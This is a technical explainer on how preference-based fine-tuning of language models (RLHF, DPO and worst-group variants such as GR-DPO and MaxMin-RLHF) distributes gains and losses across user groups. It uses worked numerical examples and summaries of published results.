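# Fairness across user groups in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

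## What it means for a group to improve

In preference-based fine-tuning, the developer of a language model shows people pairs of answers, records which answer they choose, and trains the model to write more answers like the ones they chose. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so the same round of training can improve the model for some users and worsen it for others. Researchers who study fairness across user groups measure these gains and losses separately for each group and look for training methods that distribute them differently.

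Suppose a single model serves two kinds of users and cannot tell which kind is asking. Four in five want detailed answers with reasons and examples, and the rest want only two sentences. Both preferences are common enough that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI answers, has separate codes for comments asking for shorter responses and comments praising detail. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set up a similar conflict with film reviews, in which a majority cared about positive sentiment and hardly at all about length, while a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on everyone's choices together wrote very positive sentences but ignored conciseness.

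### From choices to a trained model

Training usually starts from a reference model, which has already learned to follow instructions from good example answers. The developer samples two answers from it to the same prompt, and a person picks one. Many thousands of these picks make up the preference data.

The next step turns picks into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a reward r, standing for how much people like it, and sets

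P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Only the difference between rewards enters the formula. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no choice probability, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it does not change the best model either. Rewards therefore have no natural zero. If each group has its own reward function, comparing a reward of 3 for one group with a reward of 2 for another means little until someone chooses a zero for both, but the change in one group's reward between two models is the same whatever zero is chosen.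 Comparing the size of the changes across groups takes a further assumption, because the formula gives the same probabilities whether people choose more consistently or care more. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make that assumption explicitly by taking every user's liking for an answer to lie between 0 and 1 and using one common parameter for how reliably choices follow it.

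With rewards in hand, the developer trains the model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes to them. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the model's own answers of log(π / π_ref); it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of leaving. Without the penalty the model could wander off to answers unlike any in the data, where the estimated reward is unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

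π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a bonus for its reward. An answer that the reference model almost never writes will stay rare unless its reward is large compared with β, so a group with unusual tastes may start at a disadvantage even if training gives its choices full weight.

The route through a separate reward model goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets to the same target without one. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward through the model itself, r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z, and put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the recorded pairs:

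L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

Here y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. At the start of training π equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and training gives the most weight to the pairs the model currently orders most wrongly. The loss is averaged over pairs regardless of who made the choice, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. This makes it a pooled objective. Worst-group training modifies the average by shifting weight towards whichever group is doing worst.

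### Three baselines

Suppose the majority in the opening case gives a detailed answer a reward of 1 and a short one 0, and the minority does the reverse. The reference model writes each kind half the time, and β is 0.5. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins 64% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27), which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.57 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The exact solution is then a model that writes short answers 24% of the time. The same procedure applied to the minority's choices alone would produce a model that writes short answers 88% of the time. The table also includes a compromise between the pooled model and the reference.

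| Model | Short answers | Majority's average reward | Minority's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 24% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Compromise | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trained for the minority alone | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The minority is 0.16 better off under the compromise than under the pooled model, but 0.10 worse off than under the reference model and 0.48 worse off than under the best model it could have had. If an abstract promises improvement for a disadvantaged group, the baseline could be any of these three models.

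Published work differs on what a group's result should be compared with. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare their worst-group method mainly with ordinary training on everyone's choices, the pooled baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues measure an "alignment gap", the difference between the trained model's score and that of the group's own best model on the KL-penalised objective, using that group's reward. Brodkey and colleagues use a ratio, which they call distortion. They divide the welfare of the best fixed mix of answers for a group, within a limit on KL from the reference model, by the welfare the trained model delivers, so a distortion of 1 means the two are equal. A ratio is meaningful only if welfare has a fixed zero, which their assumption about the 0-to-1 range provides. With 0.88 as the minority's benchmark, the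 compromise has a distortion of 2.2. The minority's loss shows only when this is compared with the reference model's distortion of 1.76.

A group's gain is its result after fine-tuning minus its result under the reference model. Here, "every group improves" means that every group's gain is positive. When we compare against a different baseline, we name it. Users would have had the reference model if the developer had skipped preference training, so a negative gain can fairly be called harm from the training.

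Measuring improvement from the starting model takes any existing gaps between groups as given. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Before preference training began, the model was already worse at telling the preferred option from the other for two of the five countries. All five groups could improve from there, and those two could still trail. Comparing the shared model with the best model for each group is a better way to measure that kind of shortfall, but when groups' preferences conflict, no single model can match that standard for every group at once.

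### Pareto improvement and Pareto optimality

In economic terms, a change is a Pareto improvement if at least one group gains and no group loses. A model is Pareto optimal among the available models if switching to any other would not help one group without hurting another. The claim that every group improves is slightly stronger than a claim of Pareto improvement, which allows some groups to be unchanged.

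The pooled model in the table is Pareto optimal, because any move back towards short answers would make the majority worse off. It is not a Pareto improvement on the reference model, because the minority's score fell from 0.50 to 0.24.

Every row of that table is Pareto optimal, including the reference model. With only two answers and directly conflicting tastes, whatever one group gains the other loses, so Pareto optimality doesn't exclude any row. Both groups could gain if the model had a third answer, such as two plain sentences with the detail underneath. If both groups valued that answer at 0.7, always using it would give each group a gain of 0.2. A model that knew which group was asking could do better still.

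### Four measures that can disagree

The rewards in the table are given in the example, but in practice a researcher has to measure a group's result. Four measures are common: the training loss on the group's pairs, the model's accuracy in ranking those pairs, the estimated reward of the model's answers, and the model's win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people (or an AI judge in their place) prefer its answer to another model's.

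A model's loss can fall steadily with little improvement in its ranking accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair as correctly ranked when the model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. They trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, and its loss fell steadily. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Mostly it had widened the probability gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. The DPO formula explains why. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e^c times as probable as the chosen one, the order flips only once the loss on that pair drops to −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1 and c at 10, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Long answers can easily have a c of 10, because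 an answer's probability is a product over all its words.

Length causes a further problem when one group prefers detailed answers and another prefers short ones. Chen and colleagues point out that longer texts have lower total probability, which lowers ranking accuracy when the preferred answer is the longer one. A model could therefore score well on raw ranking accuracy for a group that likes short answers without having learned anything about that group's taste. Some papers avoid this by ranking answers by how much their probability has changed from the reference model. This measure is called reward accuracy and is easily confused with ranking accuracy.

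Loss and ranking accuracy are computed on stored pairs of answers, not on the answers the model writes. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that a model can get better at ordering these pairs while shifting probability towards bad answers that appear in no pair, so that its DPO loss improves but its win rate drops. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together during training while the model stayed close to the reference model, then moved in opposite directions as the model moved further away, even though the loss on test data was still falling.

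Estimated reward scores generated answers, but it is only as reliable as the reward model. A reward model fitted to choices pooled across groups would score the minority's answers largely by the majority's preferences.

The remaining option is win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, it is the only evaluation that accounts for both what people prefer and how often each prompt and answer comes up. Average reward also qualifies if the Bradley-Terry formula holds for the people in question. The natural measure of a group's gain is the win rate against the reference model as judged by that group's own members, with 50% meaning no difference. This win rate can fall below 50% even when everyone agrees. In Zhang and Ranganath's runs on one dialogue dataset, where a single judge model supplied every preference, win rates over the starting model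 ranged from about 34% to 70% depending on the settings. So a group's loss doesn't prove that another group's preferences prevailed, since poor optimisation could also have caused it.

The judge can also distort win rates. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for needless length, cites evidence that AI judges and reward models tend to favour longer text, although users often prefer short answers for simple tasks. An AI judge with this bias would undercount the gains that the minority in the opening case cares about.

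Ramesh and colleagues report loss and pair accuracy for the worst-off country in their survey experiment. These results are good evidence that their method ranks recorded answers more evenly across countries. They don't show whether people in the worst-off country would prefer what the model writes, and statistical testing is needed to determine whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce.

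### What counts as a group

A group is any set of users, contexts or tasks whose results are measured separately. Demographic groups and countries are the familiar kinds, partly because opinion surveys already divide respondents that way. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, also covers online communities and professional roles. A business might use customer segments or the teams inside a client company.

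When there are no group labels, researchers sometimes infer the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues fit several reward models at once and sort people among them by their choices. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, cluster film viewers by their profiles. For a set of book reviews without user profiles, they use the star rating as a proxy for taste.

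The groups may be tasks rather than people. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats kinds of reasoning problem as groups, with number puzzles in one and logic puzzles in another, and aims to keep every task from falling behind. The conflict is over how much of the training each task gets, not over which answers are right.

How finely users are divided into groups matters because every group's result is an average. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps these rates still matches the overall 50–50 split but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The same can happen within any group whose result is a single number. Groups can also overlap, and a user who belongs to several still receives only one answer.

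"Group" also has a technical meaning that doesn't involve users. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which a group is a batch of answers the model writes to the same question, 64 in that work. A reward model scores the answers, and each answer's training signal is its score minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. A few months later, Ramesh, Hu and their co-authors used the same initials for their Group Robust Preference Optimization, whose groups are countries, teams or topics. Ramesh then used GRPO in the DeepSeek sense for the 2026 work on tasks, so both meanings of "group" appear in that work. Here, GRPO always means Group Relative Policy Optimization, and the worst-group version of DPO is called GR-DPO, the other name its inventors gave it.

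## How averaging preferences can leave a group worse off

In the opening example, ordinary preference training cut the minority's average reward from 0.50 to 0.24. Everyone answered honestly, the data were unlimited and the optimiser was exact, so the objective must have caused the drop. A reward model that isn't given information about who made each choice has to fit all the choices as if one person had made them, and the preferences that fit best may not match anyone's.

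### One reward for everyone

Take a single pair of answers, and let p be the share of all recorded choices that go to the first one. If the reward model predicts q instead, its average loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. The share p is a mix of the groups' own choice probabilities. If group g supplies a share w_g of the data and picks the first answer with probability p_g, then p = Σ w_g p_g. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general version: the loss of a single reward model is lowest when its choice probabilities equal this share-weighted mix.

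In the opening example, the pooled figure of 64% for the detailed answer is 9 points from the majority's true figure and 37 points from the minority's. With two groups, each group's error is the gap between the two groups' true figures (here 46 points) multiplied by the other group's share.

With only two answers to compare, a reward model can match the groups' combined preferences exactly. Three answers give three pairwise probabilities, but the model has only two independent reward differences to match them. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that some mixtures of groups fit no single Bradley-Terry model, even when each group fits one perfectly. The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on which pairs appear most often in the data.

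### Three answers, two groups

Averaging preferences can leave a group worse off even when everybody likes one of the answers. Suppose the reference model writes answers a, b and c equally often. Group 1 supplies 80% of the data, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Group 2's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward, weighted 80/20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
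| Probability under the reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after training on the average | 39% | 22% | 39% |

Both groups start at 0.60. After training, group 1 is at about 0.71 and group 2 at about 0.53. The population average rises to 0.67, so a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that training had succeeded. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices, rather than averaging the rewards directly, gives almost the same result (0.70 and 0.53).

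A model that always wrote c would give both groups a reward of 0.80. Training makes c more common, but it raises the probability of a equally because the two have the same average reward. Group 2's favourite loses a third of its probability. If each group supplied half the data, both groups' rewards would rise to 0.62. Training leaves group 2 worse off once group 1 supplies more than about 57% of the data.

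Weakening the penalty widens the gap between the groups. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, group 1 reaches 0.78 and group 2 falls to 0.48. Optimizing the average reward makes group 2 worse off, and a weaker penalty lets the model optimize it further.

### A lower bound on the gap

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward into a bound on the alignment gap, the group's shortfall from its own best model. For group g, they state

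gap ≥ (λ / (64 β² L)) · ε(1 − w_g) / D².

The term ε measures how distinctive the group is. It compares choice probabilities using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For some other group j, ε is the distance from g to j minus the largest distance from any remaining group to j. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. The factor 1 − w_g grows as the group's share of the data shrinks, so small groups with unusual tastes face the largest guaranteed gap.

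The bound assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. D is the maximum length of a feature vector, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is positive only if the features are not redundant. The bound also assumes that the data are unlimited and that one reward model can represent the pooled mix. Finally, it assumes that every answer has at least some minimum probability under the models being compared, and L is 1 divided by that minimum. Any particular answer of a few hundred words has a tiny probability, so for real text L is enormous and the bound is close to zero. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the gap depends on than for predicting its size.

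The proof's last step also uses the reward mismatch where it should use its square. The argument as written supports at most a bound with ε(1 − w_g) squared, which is smaller because ε(1 − w_g) is below 1. The direction of the effect does not change. The bound also requires ε to be positive, which excludes a small group whose tastes lie between those of two others.

The impossibility result from Chakraborty and colleagues rules out matching every group's own best model, but it doesn't show that any group ends up below the reference model. A group with a positive alignment gap can either gain or lose average reward relative to the reference model. In the three-answer example with equal shares, each group has a gap of 0.07 and still gains 0.02. With the 80/20 split, group 1 has a gap of 0.01 and gains 0.11, while group 2 has a gap of 0.19 and loses 0.07.

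### What happened in experiments

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues also tested single-reward training on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as a comparison for their own worst-group method. GPT-4 simulated the human annotators, following instructions such as preferring answers that an elementary school student could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. They varied the ratio of the two kinds of simulated user in the training data and measured how often the reward model ranked each group's test pairs correctly.

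| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean of the two | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop comes at the first step, when the majority is only twice as large. The paper's total accuracy, an unweighted mean, also falls. Weighted by group size, accuracy is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, because the majority makes up most of the weighted average. A developer who tests on a random sample of users would see the weighted figure and have little reason to suspect a problem.

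The team then trained models on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. They repeated the test with two more pairs of preferences, concise versus very informative and friendly versus unfriendly. The table gives the minority's win rates over Tulu2-7B.

| Minority's taste | 1:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level answers | 52.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
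| Very informative answers | 54.0% | 51.7% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 52.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 45.0% |

At 10:1, all three minorities' win rates are below 50%, so these simulated users would have been better off with the model they started from. The majorities' win rates at that ratio were between 54% and 56%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each evaluation used the same 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so no single rate differs reliably from 50%. The fall from 1:1 to 10:1 in all three cases is more persuasive than any one rate. GPT-4 judged the answers, and real people might have judged them differently.

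More recent work on this question still uses artificial raters. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses three scripted groups of 20 raters. One group prefers concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, and raters follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. Simulation lets researchers know each group's true preferences, but it leaves open how sharply real users divide.

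### Pooled choices count votes

Pooled choices and averaged rewards led to nearly the same model in the three-answer example, but they can also lead to opposite ones. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO, given unlimited data from users who disagree, orders answers by their Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. The result builds on earlier work on reward models by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

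When the loss is at its minimum, the fitted rewards predict a win rate for each answer that matches the data. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest reward. (For DPO, this is the reward implied by the model itself.) Ranking answers by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by users' average reward if all users share the same rewards, but the order can differ if they don't, because a user's votes can lower an answer's win rate only so far, however much the user dislikes it.

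Shirali and colleagues give an example with two answers. Nine in ten users mildly prefer the second, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the first. The rest find the second answer offensive and give it −10 against 0.5 for the first. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But the majority chooses the second answer 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so users choose it in 56% of comparisons overall, and DPO favours it. Starting from a model that writes each answer half the time, with β at 1, training lowers the minority's average reward from −4.75 to −5.38 and raises the majority's from 0.75 to 0.78. The population average also falls, from 0.20 to 0.16.

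More data of the same kind would not help. A population in which everyone preferred the second answer by 0.24 would also choose it 56% of the time and would produce an identical dataset of anonymous single choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from such data, so a developer needs some information about who made which choices.

A compromise answer can also win without being anyone's strong favourite. In another of their examples, one group loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Medium has the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for each of the others), but it ranks first because it beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons. Depending on what people like, counting votes can select either the answer a majority mildly prefers or a compromise.

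The outcome can even depend on how often the developer includes each answer in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues describe a case with two equal groups and three answers where raising the third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two. To see how common this is, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, estimated rewards for political groups from the answers, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top choice changed for 136 of those.

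The effect was smaller in an experiment with a language model. Llama-3-8B was trained on a public preference dataset, relabelled with the pooled choices of three simulated user types who liked long, short or medium texts. A reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO model on 67.4%. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised both figures by about 4 percentage points, so disagreement among users explains only part of DPO's shortfall in this experiment.

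### How much the whole population can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much pooled training can lower average welfare in the worst case. Its measure, distortion, is the ratio that Brodkey and colleagues later applied to single groups, but calculated from the average welfare of the whole population. The paper makes the same assumptions about users: liking u ranges from 0 to 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k is the reliability parameter.

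Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Without a KL limit, RLHF can do no worse than the square of this figure, about 6.4. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in k.

In the construction behind the exponential result, the majority is the group that loses. There are three possible answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 1/k and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons include c, but the reference model almost never writes it. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the minority's votes for b can give it a slightly better record than a. The reward model therefore scores b above a. Because the KL limit prevents the model from moving much probability to c, training moves probability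 from a to b, which only the minority values.

When k is 10, a minority of 3 users in 10,000 is enough. Answer a has an average welfare of about 0.1 and answer b about 0.0003, so if c is rare enough in the reference model, the trained model provides roughly 1/300 of the welfare it could have. The other 9,997 users are much worse off than they were before training.

This result depends on the comparison data differing greatly from the reference model's outputs. Developers normally sample the pairs from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave that case open. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, by a team that includes Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is therefore more relevant to training on mismatched data than to ordinary training.

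Gölz and colleagues also show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a model that no rival within the KL limit can beat in a majority of comparisons. This guarantee applies to the population average, so a group can still end up worse off.

### Who gains and who loses

A worst-case ratio doesn't identify the losers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a formula that does, for a model that chooses between two answers to each question. They describe each person n by a vector θ_n of how much that person values each feature of an answer. A model's effects are also summed up in one vector, its impact:

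ψ = average over questions of α · (P − ½).

Here α is the difference in features between the two answers, and P is the probability that the model picks the first. Person n's welfare, relative to a coin toss between the two answers, is the dot product θ_n · ψ.

Let ψ* be the impact of the model with the highest average welfare, and ψ_pool the impact of the model trained on pooled choices. Using the pooled model instead of the best one changes person n's welfare by

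−θ_n · (ψ* − ψ_pool).

Switching from ψ* to the pooled model hurts people whose preferences point the same way as the difference and helps people whose preferences point the other way. The average change can't be positive, because ψ* is the best available. In the example with the offensive answer, each majority member gains 0.28 from the switch and each minority member loses 5.88, which is an average loss of 0.34 per person across everyone.

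Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, if the training questions match those in use, pooled training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws one labeller for each question and follows that person's choice. A group with a fifth of the labels would therefore decide a fifth of the questions. People who choose more consistently have more influence, so someone can move the model towards their own preference by always picking the side they favour, even where an honest answer would sometimes go the other way. The lottery describes a model that uses the fitted choice probabilities unchanged. With a weak KL penalty, the model favours the more popular answer more strongly than the lottery would. In the opening example, the lottery would give detailed answers 64% of the time, but the model trained with β at 0.5 gave them 76% of the time.

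The same vectors can be used to calculate how one person's data affects another person. Including person n's data in training changes person m's welfare by θ_m · (ψ − ψ_without n). Wojtowicz and colleagues call this change a participation externality, from the economic term for an effect on a bystander. Averaging it over the members of two groups shows whether one group's data helps or harms the other.

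One test of the method used Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices between language model answers, and included the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each. Pooled training left some annotators worse off than if one of the two answers had been picked at random. The model with the best average welfare also left some worse off than a random pick, so fixing the vote-counting problem alone would not protect everyone.

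The researchers fitted each annotator's preferences on 15 features and calculated the rest without fine-tuning a language model. The externalities are also hard to estimate. Estimates from two random halves of each person's choices had a correlation of only 0.39. The evidence that some people lose is stronger than the evidence for who harmed whom.

### When averaging is harmless

Pooling preferences does no harm if every group ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order. The groups can still differ in how strongly they hold those preferences, as when one group gives three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and another gives them 0, 3 and 6.

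This follows from the Borda result. If every group prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against any third answer, so y has the higher Borda count and gets the higher fitted reward. When all groups share the same ranking, training therefore shifts probability toward the answers they rank higher, and every group's average reward rises unless nobody cares which answer the model gives. This argument assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. Zhang and Ranganath's runs showed that a poorly optimised model can get worse even for users who all agree.

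People who value the same things can still rank answers differently. Two people may both value accuracy and brevity, but if one cares more about accuracy and the other about brevity, they will disagree when choosing between a more accurate answer and a shorter one. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data, participants in a food charity's allocation study mostly agreed on which features of a recipient should count in its favour, but they differed in how much weight to give them, and the average question split them about 76 to 24.

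In the language model data, the average split was about 80 to 20, and people often disagreed about whether a feature was good at all. If everyone always chose their preferred answer and labelled the same questions, pooled training would act like picking a person at random and following their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate that this rule loses 26% of the best achievable average welfare on this dataset.

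## Training that gives more weight to the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group made each choice can change how much that choice counts. The simplest scheme gives each pair the weight N / N_g, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number from that pair's group, so all groups have the same total weight. With an 80/20 split between two groups, one minority pair counts as much as four majority pairs.

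Small groups seem to need the extra weight. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on modelling how strongly people hold their preferences, examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary DPO on two datasets of real people's choices. When annotators were grouped by education, groups with few annotators tended to have lower preference margins, meaning that the model favoured their chosen answers over the rejected ones less strongly. As with the simulated users, averaging over all comparisons hid the difference.

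In the opening example, inverse-size weights split the pooled choices 50–50, so training leaves the reference model unchanged and both groups get 0.50. Compared with pooled training, the minority gains 0.26 and the majority loses 0.26. In the three-answer example, the weights have the same effect as equal shares of the data, and both groups end up slightly better off than under the reference model.

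### Unequal difficulty

Giving groups equal influence doesn't produce equal results if one group's choices are harder to learn. That group may compare answers nearly equal in quality, for example, or ask about subjects the starting model knows little about. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared weighting groups inversely to their size with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The tasks were classification, not preference learning. The table gives accuracy on the worst-off group.

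| Task | Ordinary training | Inverse-size weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

In the sentence task, the model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Inverse-size weights made the model fit this group very closely and the others less well, and the worst-off group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Group DRO did better on all three tasks, although its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

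Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training because suitable fixed weights are hard to find and, for neural networks, may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), some set of fixed weights has the worst-group solution among its optima, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the worst-group problem itself. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. In the paper's non-convex counterexample, which has two data points and a single parameter, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

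### How GR-DPO works

GR-DPO applies group DRO to preference data. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or number to each prompt, compute the DPO loss L_g separately for each group, and look for the model that solves

min over π of max over g of L_g(π).

This is the same as minimising Σ α_g L_g(π) against the least favourable weights α, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The training algorithm changes the weights and the model in turn:

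1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset and note its group g.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss · N / N_g), where η is a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model on the pair, multiplying the usual DPO step by α_g · N / N_g.

The factor N / N_g is the inverse-size weight, so GR-DPO corrects for group size and adds a correction for difficulty. Leaving that factor out, the model's parameters move in the direction

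α_g · β · σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

GR-DPO scales every ordinary DPO step for group g by the weight α_g. The ordinary step is largest for pairs the model orders wrongly.

Suppose two groups of equal size have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.4 and 0.9. For simplicity, this example updates both weights at once from the groups' average losses, as a full-batch version of the algorithm does. With η = 1, the weights become proportional to 0.5 · e^0.4 = 0.75 and 0.5 · e^0.9 = 1.23. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same for another round, the weights would be about 0.27 and 0.73. Every group's DPO loss is 0.69 at the start of training, so a loss of 0.9 means the model now fits the second group's preferences worse than it did at the start.

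The weights depend on all the losses a group has accumulated, so a group that catches up keeps its high weight until its loss falls below the other group's. This works well when a group's loss is high because training has neglected it, but some loss is unavoidable. If 90% of one group's members prefer the same response in every pair, the lowest possible loss for that group is 0.33, compared with 0.67 for a group where only 60% do. With both groups at their minimum and η = 1, ten updates would move 97% of the weight to the second group, even though its loss can't fall any further.

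Ramesh and colleagues also apply the method to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and call the result GR-IPO. When each pair has only one recorded choice, DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers without limit. IPO replaces DPO's loss with (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the increase, relative to the reference model, in the chosen answer's log-probability lead over the rejected one. This loss is zero when h equals 1/(2β), so training has a definite target. If training changes only the model's last layer, each GR-IPO update is a weighted regression with an exact solution.

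### What the convergence result covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected worst-group loss is within O(T^(−1/2)) of the lowest achievable, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a loss that is convex, bounded and limited in how fast it can change, and parameters that stay within a bounded convex set. DPO meets these conditions if training changes only the last layer of the model. The proof doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many layers. The bound also applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, whereas the algorithm returns the parameters from the last step.

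Group size still affects how fast training converges. The full bound is proportional to the square root of N / N_min, where N is the total size of all groups and N_min is the size of the smallest. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, reaching a given bound takes 50 times as many steps as it would with two equal groups.

A low worst-group loss on the training data may not carry over to new data. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks could fit every group's training examples almost perfectly, which left group DRO with no losses to rebalance. On the face photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%.

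### One model for everyone

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model for each group. If there are no group labels, it first infers the groups from people's choices. It then repeatedly computes the average reward of the current model's answers for each group and updates the model to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. The updates use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps.

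An earlier algorithm selected the worst group at each step and gave it all the weight. In group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually instead was important for stability.

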